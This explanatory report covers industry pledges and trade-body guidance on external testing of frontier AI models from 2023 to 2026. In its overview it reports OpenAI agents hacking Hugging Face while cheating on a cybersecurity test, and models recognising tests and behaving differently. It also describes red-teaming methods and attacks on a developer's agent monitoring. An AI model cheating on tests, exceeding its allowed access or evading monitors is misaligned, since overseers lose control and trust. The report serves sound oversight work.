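# Industry-Written Norms for External Testing of Frontier AI Models, 2023 to 2026

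## What external testing means and who writes the rules for it

External testing of a frontier AI model means that people not employed by its developer examine the model, its safeguards or the developer's safety claims. Since July 2023, the companies that build the most capable models, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, have promised such testing in pledges to governments, guidance from their trade body and their own safety policies. These promises have little legal backing, so what an outside tester gets to see depends mostly on the wording a company accepted and how the company interprets it.

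A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the most capable level of its time, so the set of such models changes as the field advances. Each pledge defines the term differently. Sixteen companies signed commitments at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. AGORA's archived copy, *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), defines frontier AI as highly capable general-purpose models or systems that "match or exceed the capabilities present in the most advanced models". The definition specifies no test score or amount of computing power, and on a strict reading it excludes a model that is only close to the best.

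### Why developers test, and what an outsider adds

A model that learns from a large share of the world's writing can pick up dangerous abilities its developer never intended, such as helping with nerve agents, along with the useful ones. The developer has to test the model to find out. In a report on capability assessments, the Frontier Model Forum, the trade body of the leading developers, lists the usual subjects of these tests: help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, automated cyberattacks, and AI research that a model does on its own. Some developers also test whether a model deceives people or undermines their control of it.

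Developers use the test results to decide whether a model needs extra safeguards. Most large developers publish a safety framework, a policy that sets out which abilities the company treats as dangerous, how it tests for them and how it responds to the results. When a model reaches a capability threshold, the level at which the framework requires extra safeguards, the developer might hold back its release or make it refuse certain requests. The worry now includes what models do themselves as well as how customers misuse them. In 2026, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, OpenAI's own agents hacked into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while trying to cheat on a cybersecurity test.

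A developer that tests its own model has a release date to meet and a product to sell. Rumman Chowdhury, who heads the evaluation group Humane Intelligence, told a workshop that "companies write their own tests and they grade themselves", which can bias the results, according to Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations*. Outsiders may also know more. A company with few microbiologists will struggle to judge whether a model's laboratory advice would work, and in some weapons fields the relevant data are secret. The volume on third-party assessment in the Frontier Model Forum's *Implementing Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* sorts outsiders' contributions into confirming the developer's work, testing its claims by other methods, and supplying missing expertise.

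Anthropic also has reason to use external testers because it will not publish some of the evidence behind its safety claims, on the grounds that this evidence could help attackers or competitors. Its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) sets out an arrangement in which an outsider sees that evidence and can tell the public whether the conclusions hold.

External testers are also limited by weaknesses in the science of evaluation. In NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how people might lose control of AI, says that test results may reveal little beyond the settings tested. Evaluators also worry that models increasingly recognise tests and behave differently in them. Mallen still thinks the findings can be informative. For example, he sees fairly strong evidence that when current systems cheat on a task,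 they are not pursuing a long-term goal of their own.

An outside evaluator is not automatically independent. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, has disclosed that its work with unreleased models and its free use of companies' computing power give it a reason to stay on good terms with those companies. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) reports that Anthropic treats independence as a separate requirement for an evaluator, alongside expertise, sufficient access and freedom to publish.

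### Four activities under one name

A third-party evaluator is an organisation outside the developer that designs or runs tests of this kind. Examples include METR, which measures how well models carry out long tasks on their own; Apollo Research, which looks for scheming (a model covertly pursuing aims its developer did not intend); and SecureBio, which tests models' abilities in biology. A freelance chemist whom a developer pays to attack a model for a week also does external testing but is not a third-party evaluator. A promise of "external testing" can refer to any of four activities, which are used to answer different questions.

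To measure a model's abilities, testers give it questions or tasks and score its responses. The difficulty is getting the model to perform as well as it can. A model that refuses a question about pathogens gets the same score as one that does not know the answer, and a tester who cannot tell them apart may report a dangerous model as safe. Turning the safeguards off usually helps with this kind of testing.

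Red teaming means trying to make a model behave harmfully or to defeat its safeguards, in order to find weaknesses. The safeguards have to be on during these tests, in the form users will meet. Testers write jailbreaks (prompts that get past a model's safety training), press the model repeatedly over a long conversation, or name a chemical in an unusual notation that a filter might miss. The target can also be a company's internal defences. METR lists a three-week exercise from March 2026 in which one of its staff attacked part of the system Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents and found several new vulnerabilities.

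A reviewer of the developer's evidence reads what the company did and judges whether its conclusion follows, and may run no new tests. For METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, which covers a risk report Anthropic issued in February 2026, the reviewers had a version of the report with five passages that the public version lacks, a draft of an internal review, and answers to more than two dozen questions. A reviewer can catch an overconfident inference this way. But the Frontier Model Forum itself points out that documents describe safeguards as their designers intended them, and a reviewer who doesn't test the model will miss a filter that fails in operation.

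An audit examines whether a company ran the tests its framework prescribes, on the version it released, and whether it acted when a result crossed a threshold. A developer could ignore its own policy and still release a harmless model, and the other three activities might never reveal the lapse. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) defines auditing more fully as third-party verification of a developer's safety and security claims, plus evaluation of its systems and practices against relevant standards, with deep access to non-public information. The paper came out with the launch of AVERI, a nonprofit founded by a former OpenAI policy chief. The paper grades audits from AAL-1, a time-limited check of a system, to AAL-4, continuous verification meant to withstand deception. According to Fortune (2026), the lowest grade resembles what AI companies already allow. The Forum's volume on third-party assessment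 is the industry's main joint guidance on outside assessors. It includes much on models and evidence but, because it excludes auditing, little on whether a company follows its own rules.

### What a tester gets to see

Access means everything the developer gives a tester: the version of the model, tools, documents, time, contact with staff and the right to publish. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, arranged most of the possibilities by depth. In plain terms, and with staff access added, they run as follows:

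- The public product. Anyone can test it after release, but its safeguards may hide what the model can do, usage limits keep samples small, and any danger a tester finds has already reached users.
- The model before release, through prompts and answers only. This is the basic form of pre-deployment testing, and specialists call it black-box access.
- A version with fewer safeguards. The developer switches off the filters that screen prompts and answers, or supplies a "helpful-only" model that never went through training to avoid harm.
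- Visible reasoning, or chain of thought: the text a model writes on the way to its answer. It helps a tester distinguish a model that cannot do a task from one that will not.
- The model's workings. Grey-box access covers such things as the probability the model assigns to each possible next word, and the ability to train it further on the tester's own data. With white-box access a tester can inspect and alter the model's internal states.
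- Internal documents. These range from a list of safeguards to full test reports and transcripts. At the thin end is a bare assurance: OpenAI once attested to METR that METR's findings did not contradict its own.
- Staff and offices. Six METR employees now have Anthropic hardware, office space and internal access roughly equal to that of its risk assessment teams, though customer data, legally privileged material and model architecture stay off limits, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. An evaluator who works inside a developer on such terms is an embedded evaluator.

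Any of these can lose its value if evaluators have too little time. Charnock and colleagues found that outside evaluators had about a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which is enough time to run existing tests and find obvious weaknesses, but seldom enough to design a new test or repeat one that failed.

Developers have reasons to stop partway down the list. A tester who sees word probabilities can work out details of a model's size and architecture, and a leaked account of a filter's weak spots would help attackers. Supervising visitors also takes staff time. Charnock and colleagues expect precautions used in other industries, such as temporary accounts and on-site reading rooms, to contain most of the risk. The analogy is reasonable, but they do not test it at an AI company.

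### Degrees of industry authorship

A norm is industry-written to the extent that the companies it covers control its wording and judge their own compliance. Company policies fit this definition best. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each wrote a safety framework, and each can change its framework without anyone else's approval.

Rivals in a trade body have to agree on a text, and they can most easily agree on a description of what they already do. The Frontier Model Forum presents its guidance on outside assessment as a record of "current and emerging practices rather than prescribed standards", so a member cannot really breach it.

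Pledges to governments look more like public rules than company policies do, but they still depend on the companies' consent. The British and South Korean governments announced the Seoul commitments, yet AGORA classifies them as a document proposed by a private-sector company. The US president and six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence of September 2026, which Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes as voluntary. The accord establishes no common auditor or single testing method. Business Standard's *US AI accord* reports that the companies will meet among themselves to set standards. Such pledges are still less purely the industry's work than company policies are, because a government may obtain a promise that no company would have volunteered.

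A statute binds companies that never agreed to it, and a regulator or court can punish a breach. The EU's AI Act is a statute, but the access terms in its accompanying Code of Practice are for companies that sign the code. Those terms call for "appropriate" access for outside evaluators and at least 20 business days for most model evaluations. NPR reports that the Act recommends that large developers use third-party evaluators but does not require it, while Fortune notes that some people read the Act and the Code as implying a need for independent auditors.

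Evaluators have written rules too. Several evaluation organisations have adopted AEF-1, a standard that sets "minimum operating conditions" for their work and has them answer questions about conflicts of interest. The standard does not let them demand anything from a developer, but their disclosures show where conditions fell short. In its AEF-1 disclosure on OpenAI's Astra model, SecureBio reported that it received four business days of testing, although OpenAI had agreed to five; according to the standard, an independent evaluation often needs at least 20. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told NPR that the companies "have all the bargaining power" and that only legal mandates would change this.

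Industry wording can also enter public standards. In September 2025, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology was preparing a standard for testing AI systems. The Frontier Model Forum, a trade body, recommended separate guidance for advanced models in its *FMF Comments on NIST Outline of Draft TEVV Standard* (2025) and pointed to its own reports as a record of the practices to include. Governments also write such guidance without the companies. For example, *Best practice for automated evaluation of large language models* (2026), by Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources, presents advice from an international network that includes the Australian AI Safety Institute.

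### The main industry-written texts

The exact dates of the Forum's texts come from the Frontier Model Forum's *Publications* page.

- July 2023: White House voluntary commitments.
- 26 July 2023: announcement of the Frontier Model Forum.
- September 2023: Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, first version.
- 24 October 2023: Frontier Model Forum, *What is Red Teaming?*
- December 2023: OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, first version.
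- May 2024: Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, first version.
- 21 May 2024: Frontier AI Safety Commitments, Seoul.
- 31 July 2024: Frontier Model Forum, *Early Best Practices for Frontier AI Safety Evaluations*.
- 8 November 2024: Frontier Model Forum, *Components of Safety Frameworks*.
- 20 December 2024: Frontier Model Forum, *Preliminary Taxonomy of Pre-Deployment Frontier AI Safety Evaluations*.
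- 22 April 2025: Frontier Model Forum, *Frontier Capability Assessments*.
- 4 August 2025: Frontier Model Forum, *Third-Party Assessments*.
- September 2026: *We Must Pace the Frontier*, by Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei.
- 29 September 2026: White House Accord on Super Intelligence.
- 15 October 2026: Anthropic, *An update on independent evaluators*.

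## What companies promised governments in 2023, 2024 and 2026

Frontier developers have promised governments three times that outsiders would help check their work, with a different role for the outsiders each time. Under the White House voluntary commitments of July 2023, outside experts were to attack the model itself. In the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, made at Seoul in May 2024, the companies promised to assess the risks of their models, with outsiders' findings as one thing an assessment should consider. Under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence of September 2026, an outside auditor examines whether a company's internal controls work.

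The names of the signatories in the table come from Davis Wright Tremaine's *White House Announces Voluntary AI Governance Commitments from Seven Leading Companies*, AGORA's copy of the Seoul text, and Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*.

| Company | White House, July 2023 | Seoul, original list, May 2024 | White House accord, September 2026 |
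|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Amazon, Microsoft | Yes | Yes | No |
| Inflection | Yes | Yes | No |
| xAI | No | Yes | Yes |
| Nvidia | No | No | Yes |
| Cohere, G42, IBM, Mistral AI, Naver, Samsung Electronics, Technology Innovation Institute, Zhipu.ai | No | Yes | No |

### July 2023: experts attack the model

In the introduction to *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023), the White House states that companies have a duty to make products safe before releasing them to the public, which means submitting them to external testing and publishing the results. The companies agreed only to the eight commitments that follow, which are narrower than the introduction.

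Commitment 1 is to "internal and external red-teaming of models or systems", in areas that include misuse, societal risks and national security. Whenever a company brings out a major new model that the commitments cover, it must have the model red-teamed under a detailed programme that makes use of "independent domain experts". The companies also promise to give significant attention to five subjects:

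- whether the model makes biological, chemical or radiological weapons easier to develop, acquire or use;
- whether it helps people find and exploit security flaws, with the caveat that the same skill is useful to defenders;
- what it can do when connected to tools and other systems, including physical ones;
- whether it can copy itself;
- societal risks such as bias and discrimination.

A developer breaks this commitment if only its own staff test a major new model. The commitment doesn't specify how many outside experts must take part or for how long, and it doesn't give them the right to test a version without safeguards or to publish what they find. Hiring a virologist on a short contract would satisfy it, as would giving a third-party evaluator months of access.

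GovAI's *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context* points out that the commitment includes no formal process for using test results in release decisions, such as a rule that senior staff must see them first. The commitment also leaves open whether outside experts get the version that is about to be released. Developers often keep training a model after the testers have seen it, so the experts may have tested a version that behaves differently from the product.

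Commitment 4 concerns outsiders the company did not choose. Because weaknesses may remain "even after robust red-teaming", the companies promise bounties, contests or prizes for outsiders who responsibly disclose them. A company can instead add its AI systems to its existing bug bounty programme, which pays people who report ordinary software flaws. This is a small step for a large technology company. The commitment sets no minimum reward and no deadline for fixing reported flaws, and it does not protect researchers if the company suspends the accounts they used to find them.

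Under commitment 6 the companies publish a report for every significant new public release within scope. These reports, which developers now usually call system cards, should cover:

- the safety evaluations the company carried out, including those for dangerous capabilities "to the extent that these are responsible to publicly disclose";
- limitations in performance that affect where the model is suitable for use;
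- effects on societal risks such as fairness and bias;
- the results of adversarial testing used to judge the model's fitness for deployment.

The exception for dangerous capabilities has a sensible purpose, because a full account of how a model helped with a toxin could be harmful. But the company decides what is responsible to disclose. It also doesn't have to name its outside testers, describe their access or separate their findings from its own. A reader of a fully compliant report might learn that external red teaming took place but very little about what it found.

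### Which models the 2023 promises covered

A scope clause limits the commitments that mention particular models to generative models that are "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier". The White House named GPT-4, Claude 2, PaLM 2, Titan and, for images, DALL-E 2 as that frontier. Every model on the market in July 2023 was therefore exempt from these commitments. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine read the commitments as applying only to the next generation of models.

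Whether the clause covers later models depends on what "current" means. If it means July 2023, the clause covers any later model more powerful than those listed, which within a couple of years would include most large developers' new flagships. If it means the time of each release, the clause covers a new model only if it is more powerful than everything already released. A company in second place could then keep releasing flagships without being expected to have them externally red-teamed. The list of named models supports the July 2023 reading, but the wording allows either, and there is no agreed measure of which model is "overall more powerful".

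In September 2023 the administration obtained commitments from eight more companies: Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI. *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023), the text the White House published then, differs in scope. It covers models more powerful than "the current most advanced model produced by the company making the commitment".

Suppose the industry's best model scores 100 on some agreed measure and a company's own best scores 70. If the company releases a model that scores 80, the September clause covers it but the July clause doesn't (assuming the best score in July was also 100). The September wording suited the newcomers, most of which were some way behind the leaders. Under the July wording, several of them might have promised nothing about any model they were likely to build.

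The new clause also has a gap, because it exempts any model weaker than the company's flagship. A leading developer could release a cheaper model that is slightly weaker than its best but still strong enough to be dangerous, without having to red-team it. On the fixed-date reading of the July clause, that model would be covered if it were more powerful than GPT-4. Each clause therefore covers some models that the other does not. The September text does not amend the July text, so the original seven companies seem to have kept the old scope.

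The September version also loosened the red-teaming commitment. The companies now accept it "in a manner consistent with privacy laws, regulations and contractual obligations". Unlike privacy law, contracts are partly under a company's control, so it could sign one that keeps testers away from a customer's system. The commitment also now covers the five subjects only "where relevant to the model's capabilities and use case". That is reasonable for a company like Adobe, whose image generator has little need for a self-replication test. But the company decides which capabilities are relevant before testing, and sometimes only a test can show that.

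Neither 2023 text sets an end date. In both, the companies "intend" the commitments to hold until regulations on substantially the same issues come into force. Neither text has an enforcement mechanism. Davis Wright Tremaine saw one possible route to enforcement in Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act, which prohibits unfair and deceptive practices, because the commission has treated a broken public promise as a violation. Someone would still have to show that a company had broken its promise, which is difficult when the promise specifies so little.

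### May 2024: the company assesses its own risks

The sixteen companies that signed at Seoul included firms from South Korea, the United Arab Emirates, France, Canada and China, whereas the seven firms of July 2023 were all American. More organisations had joined by 7 February 2025, according to the British government's page for the commitments.

In one sentence near the start, the companies "affirm their commitment to implement current best practices" and list the eight White House commitments in the same order. The list includes external red teaming (now "for severe and novel threats"), incentives for third-party reporting, and public reports on what a model can do. It omits the White House references to independent domain experts and all major releases, as well as the details of what a public report should contain.

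The Seoul promise is broader in one respect, because its definition of frontier AI includes models that only equal the best and does not exempt models already on the market. The promise refers to "current best practices", so it becomes more demanding if the industry's testing improves, without companies signing anything new. It might also become less demanding if everyone tests less, and most of the organisations whose practice counts here are signatories.

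The main part of the Seoul text is eight numbered paragraphs about how a company manages risk. In paragraph I, the companies say they will assess the risks of their frontier models across the whole life of the system. They must do this before deployment, but before and during training only "as appropriate". The wording on outside evaluation is weaker. Risk assessments "should also consider results from internal and external evaluations as appropriate", with independent third-party evaluators, home governments and other bodies those governments choose given as examples of evaluators.

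This text is the first of the three to mention third-party evaluators by that name, but it gives them a modest role. Companies have a duty to consider external results "as appropriate", but this duty doesn't require them to commission any, and a company that has none can decide for itself whether that is a problem. The affirmation of external red teaming fills some of this gap, but the text doesn't connect it to the duty to consider results. A developer could hire red teamers under the affirmation and leave their findings out of the assessment under paragraph I.

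Other paragraphs link test results to the decision to release, a link GovAI found missing in 2023. Under paragraph II, each company sets thresholds at which a severe risk would be intolerable, with input from trusted actors, including home governments "as appropriate". Under paragraph IV, it promises "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if it can't keep risks below those thresholds. On its face, this is the strongest commitment in any of the three texts, but each company judges for itself whether it has stayed under the thresholds it set.

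In paragraph VII, the companies promise to disclose publicly how they carry out the earlier paragraphs, except where this would increase risk or reveal sensitive commercial information "to a degree disproportionate to the societal benefit". Commercial sensitivity alone therefore doesn't justify withholding information, but only the company weighs it against the societal benefit. The companies should still share what they withhold with trusted actors such as their home governments, again "as appropriate".

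Paragraph VIII requires companies to explain "how, if at all", governments, civil society, academics and the public take part in assessing the risks of the models, judging whether the safety framework is adequate, and checking whether the company adheres to it. The words "if at all" allow a company to comply in full by stating that no outsider takes part in any of these. The requirement still has some value, because a company that keeps outsiders away must say so in public, where journalists and competitors can compare it with others. The paragraph also names adherence as something outsiders might check, as an auditor would, which the 2023 commitments did not do.

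The only commitment with a deadline was to show how they had done all this "by publishing a safety framework focused on severe risks" before the next AI summit, held in Paris in February 2025. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) count twelve companies that published such frameworks after the Seoul summit. The signatories reserved the right to change their approach as the science develops, provided they announce and explain the change.

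The Seoul commitments therefore give outsiders a view of the company's own reasoning about risk. In 2023, a red teamer could find that a model gave working instructions for making a toxin, whatever its developer believed. A reader of a safety framework learns which capabilities worry the company and what it plans to do about them, but has to take the underlying test results largely on trust. There is still good reason for the change, because a red team's finding is of little use if nobody has decided beforehand which findings would stop a release.

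### September 2026: an auditor checks the controls

Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, drafted the 2026 accord that President Donald Trump signed, according to reports that rely on unnamed sources. *How Zuckerberg shaped Trump’s AI industry pledge* (Gold, 2026) traces the idea to a conversation at a state dinner for the Chinese president Xi Jinping in late September, where Zuckerberg sat next to Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House. The two discussed concerns about AI regulation, according to NDTV's *How State Dinner Chat Led To Big Tech's New AI Pact* (2026). Zuckerberg then spoke to Jensen Huang of Nvidia and sent a draft to other executives before they met Trump for lunch on 29 September.

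Politico confirmed the account with five people familiar with the meeting (Stan, 2026, *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord*). Two of them said that Huang and administration officials helped shape the text. Meta declined to comment. The evidence for Zuckerberg's role is fairly good for anonymous sourcing, since two newsrooms reported the same story. It is unclear how much the officials changed.

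The accord fits on one page and has the subtitle "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". Trump signed it with Zuckerberg, Huang, Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Elon Musk of xAI and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president. Jeff Bezos of Amazon and Satya Nadella of Microsoft came to the lunch and did not sign, although both companies had signed in 2023 and 2024. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes much of the text, which sets out four "layers of controls and audits":

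1. Internal controls. The company monitors "the capabilities and alignment of its models during training and deployment" in areas like cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and makes sure its models do not hack into or access technical systems in unintended ways. Alignment here means whether a model does what its developer wants.
2. An internal team. It ensures that the controls, monitoring and detection operate as intended and that the company fixes any problems.
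3. An outside auditor. The company works with "an independent external auditor or evaluator", who assesses independently whether the controls, monitoring and detection "are operating as intended".
4. A board committee. Independent directors oversee the teams that run the controls, receive reports from the internal and external auditors, and ensure that the company remedies what they find.

Press accounts disagree about how firmly the companies committed to this. Mascellino and Hindustan Times describe what companies "should" do. Yeni Şafak's *Trump signs 'Super Intelligence' safety accord with tech CEOs* says they are obliged to do it, and Business Standard reports that they have committed to working with an auditor. The accord's closing statement does commit the six signatories, so one that never engaged an outside auditor would break its word. In it, they call the controls and audits critical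 whether or not the law requires them, and add that "each of our companies are committed to doing this".

For companies that did not sign, the accord is still in effect a recommendation. Its opening refers to "every company that is training and deploying frontier models", a larger group than the six signatories, but the others have promised nothing. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), a law firm's briefing, notes that far more companies deploy models than train them and that it is not yet clear whether deployers will adopt the accord.

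The words "operating as intended" define the auditor's task. The internal team applies the same standard, and the company presumably decides what is intended. If a developer designed a monitoring system to catch nine in ten attempts by its AI agents to reach outside servers, and the system did so, an auditor could complete the task by confirming that rate. Someone else would have to judge whether nine in ten is enough, and whether the model can help a person make a weapon, which is the question a red teamer started with in 2023.

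An auditor might also read the accord more strictly. Under the accord, the controls are meant to ensure that models do not hack into other systems, and the auditor might take that outcome as the intention. Testing it would mean attacking the controls, perhaps with a model that is trying to get out. The accord permits this kind of audit but doesn't require it, so a company and its auditor will choose the kind of audit when they write the contract.

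There is a case for examining controls in 2026, because the Hugging Face attack and other incidents that year came from agents that developers were running in their own tests. The 2023 red-teaming commitment applied to public releases, and red teaming shortly before release comes too late to prevent such incidents. Monitoring during training is the right thing to check, and the 2023 text did not require an outsider to check it. The accord also leaves the earlier promises in place, at least on paper, since Crowell & Moring describe the four layers as additional to any other precautions. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI therefore still owe external red teaming under the 2023 and 2024 texts, whatever their auditors do.

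The accord gives the public less information than either earlier text. The outside auditor reports to the board committee, and none of the four layers requires publication. A company that received a damning assessment could show it only to that committee and still comply with the accord, as long as it fixed the problems.

Desai (2026), who heads an assessment firm, objects in *Schellman CEO* that the accord also does not define who may do the audits, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two developers could therefore keep the same promise with audits of very different rigour. One might hire the firm that helped design its controls, or agree a scope that omits the largest risks. Desai's firm sells accredited AI assessments and would gain from stricter entry rules, but the accord does leave these points undefined.

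### What had happened by the end of 2026

Stan reports that the accord has no penalties or timeline. Trump called it "morally binding" and "almost like a constitution", but nobody can enforce it in court. Because there is no timeline, a signatory that had not engaged an auditor by December 2026 could say it still intended to.

Common standards would make such an excuse harder to defend. The signatories' planned meetings on standards are the accord's only mechanism for filling its gaps. On 6 November, Desai was still describing minimum qualifications for assessors and disclosure of conflicts as things the companies had an opportunity to set up. Crowell & Moring warn that the meetings may raise antitrust concerns, and plaintiffs have already sued over the companies' alleged coordination to slow AI development.

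Anthropic's decision to give METR staff inside access that autumn might count as an outside assessment under the accord, though METR's task of examining the evidence behind Anthropic's safety claims is broader than the accord requires.

Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" on 4 October. Its leaders include Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, and Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission. It has 120 days, until the start of February 2027, to report on the risks and opportunities of AI. Its task, as Crowell & Moring describes it, does not include checking whether the six companies have kept their promises.

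In 2023, the White House called the commitments a first step towards "binding obligations" and said new laws would be necessary. The accord's signatories say only that, over time, "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations". Some states have already acted, and Crowell & Moring point to a safety audit requirement in Illinois and new Californian laws that create a process for validating AI auditors. In Congress, the proposed FRONTIER Act would address many of the same subjects as the accord, including independent third-party evaluation.

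## The Frontier Model Forum's guidance on third-party assessment

None of the three pledges to governments explains how an outside test should work. The fullest joint account from the large American developers is the Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments*, a technical report dated 4 August 2025. It describes the kinds of work an outside assessor can do, the access each requires and the limits of each, and it leaves nearly every decision to the developer.

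### The Forum and its membership terms

The companies that the Frontier Model Forum's guidance concerns also fund and oversee the Forum. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded it in July 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined in May 2024. It is a 501(c)(6) organisation, the US tax category for trade associations. According to the Forum's *Our mission*, it does not lobby, and its members fund it through fees and have representatives on the board that oversees it. The Forum's *Annual Report FY 2024-2025* lists one board member from each of the six companies, most of them in policy or public affairs jobs, and operating revenue of $3 million for the 2025 financial year.

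For membership purposes, the Frontier Model Forum counts a general-purpose model as frontier if it outperforms every other model that has been in wide use for at least 12 months, so a company doesn't need to have the most capable model to join. The Forum's *Membership* page also requires members to publish guidelines for evaluating and reducing the risks of their models, and to show that their safety reviews "may lead to the delay or suspension of model deployment". Members must also give evidence that they support AI safety research, "including both third-party evaluations and independent studies" of AI's effects on society.

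The last condition is the only one about outsiders, and it treats their evaluations as research that a member should support. It does not require a member to let anyone test its unreleased models, and a grant might be enough to meet it. The Forum's founding members and several philanthropies set up the $12 million AI Safety Fund, which paid SecureBio to develop a test of 322 questions on practical problems in virology research. Any developer can use that test, but a company that helped fund it has not given outsiders access to its models by doing so. The criteria include no penalty for a member that stops meeting them.

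### Earlier guidance on testing

Three months after the White House commitments promised external red teaming, the Frontier Model Forum's *What is Red Teaming?* (2023) acknowledged that the meaning of the term was unclear. The Forum defined it as "a structured process for probing AI systems and products" to find harmful capabilities, harmful outputs or threats to infrastructure. This definition covers testing by a company's own staff as well as by outsiders. *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (2024) cited the Forum's acknowledgment to support its criticism that red teaming, as a US executive order had just described it, was "strikingly vague".

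In July 2024, the Forum addressed evaluations more broadly in *Early Best Practices for Frontier AI Safety Evaluations*, which drew on interviews and workshops with safety experts at member companies. It reported little scientific consensus on how best to evaluate particular dangers. In a progress update that August, the Forum listed some of the decisions evaluators face, including how much testing is enough and how much of their methods and data to disclose. The 2025 report does not settle either question, though both directly affect outside testers.

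In December 2024, the Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Taxonomy of Pre-Deployment Frontier AI Safety Evaluations* offered a first set of common categories, because evaluations differed so much in method, purpose and terminology. A series of longer reports on how companies carry out their safety frameworks followed in 2025. The first, *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), covered developers' own tests and explicitly excluded third-party assessment. The fourth covered third-party assessment, after reports on thresholds and safeguards.

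### Three functions and one example

Under a typical safety framework, the developer's own staff assess a model in two stages. They test whether it has crossed a capability threshold, and if it has, they test whether the safeguards bring the risk down far enough. In the Frontier Model Forum's account, outsiders can help at both stages but do not replace the internal teams. Their work can serve three functions:

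- Confirmation: the assessor examines how the developer carried out its own assessment and whether the evidence supports the conclusions.
- Robustness: the assessor examines the developer's safety claims by methods different from the developer's.
- Supplementation: the assessor adds expertise or capacity to the developer's internal testing.

One of the Forum's examples helps tell these apart. A developer reports that its model falls just below a capability threshold for autonomous AI research. The Forum gives no figures, so suppose the threshold is 25 successes on 50 research tasks and the developer counted 23.

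### Confirmation

Replication testing means running the developer's tests again. An assessor might repeat all the evaluations if the risk is high enough and resources allow. More commonly, according to the Frontier Model Forum, assessors concentrate on results that are surprising, critical to safety or close to a threshold. The Forum says replication becomes "helpful" for results close to a threshold, such as the 23 out of 50. The assessor would use the same prompts, settings and scoring rules. If a faulty scoring script had marked three correct solutions as wrong, the real count would be 26, the model would be over the threshold, and the developer would have to apply the safeguards in its framework.

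Chance could also explain the result, because a model's answers vary from one run to the next. If the model had an independent 46% chance of completing each task, a second run would reach 25 successes about one time in three with no change in its ability. Under the same assumption, running the full set ten times would cut the standard error from about seven percentage points to about two. The developer could then take a four-point gap more seriously, but the runs would cost ten times as much.

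The Forum suggests that replication use a near-identical version of the model and full documentation of the original procedure, though it admits this is often difficult. It also accepts that exact replication may be impossible if the developer used techniques or infrastructure it cannot safely share.

In a methodology review, the assessor studies the design of the tests without running any. The assessor asks whether the tests measure the ability in question, whether they miss important tasks or kinds of user, and whether the scoring and statistics are sound. If most of the 50 tasks were short programming puzzles, a result of either 23 or 26 would be weak evidence of research ability. The Forum gives similar examples from other fields. A test of pathogen knowledge may measure general microbiology rather than the ability to make a weapon, and a hacking exercise may reward puzzle-solving more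 than skill at real attacks.

Reviewers need the test specifications, the reasoning behind them, the scoring rules and the statistical methods. The Forum thinks these reviews are most useful early, while the developer can still change the design. It admits they cannot catch mistakes that appear only when someone runs the tests, so a reviewer would probably miss a faulty scoring script.

A holistic review covers the whole argument from the test results to the decision. The developer may set this out as a safety case, a structured argument that the system is safe for a particular use. In the example, the claim might be that the model cannot do AI research by itself, and the reviewer would ask what else must be true for a result of 23 out of 50 to support it. One unstated assumption might be that nobody could get better results from the model with better tools. The Forum also tells reviewers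 to look for circular arguments, selective use of data, and cases where the developer treats a failure to find danger as proof that there is none.

This review needs the most documents: the risk analysis, a description of the system and the assessment methods, the test evidence, and the thresholds and criteria behind the decision. Two reviewers may still judge the same argument differently, and their conclusions may become outdated as the system changes. Because they don't test the model themselves, they are also less likely than a red team to find a new way around its safeguards.

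### Robustness

In an open-ended assessment, the outside assessor chooses the method. METR, which the Frontier Model Forum names as an example along with Apollo Research, could test the model using METR's own research tasks and tools. If the model did much better on those tasks, the developer would learn that its 50 tasks had understated the model's ability. A faithful replication could not reveal this problem, because it would repeat any flaws in the original design.

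The Forum suggests that "a representative model version and existing documentation may be sufficient" for an open-ended assessment. The model can be one the developer is preparing to release or one already on the market, so the assessment doesn't have to happen before deployment. The Forum cautions that outside evaluators' methods vary in quality, that few people combine skill in drawing out a model's abilities with deep knowledge of a field such as biology, and that new tests can take a lot of time and money to develop.

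Most of the pledges call adversarial testing "red teaming." In the example, it would be needed if the model crossed the threshold and the developer added safeguards for testers to attack. The Forum suggests giving testers a model with representative safeguards, a list of known weaknesses so that they don't spend time rediscovering them, and a clear statement of what content the developer's policy forbids.

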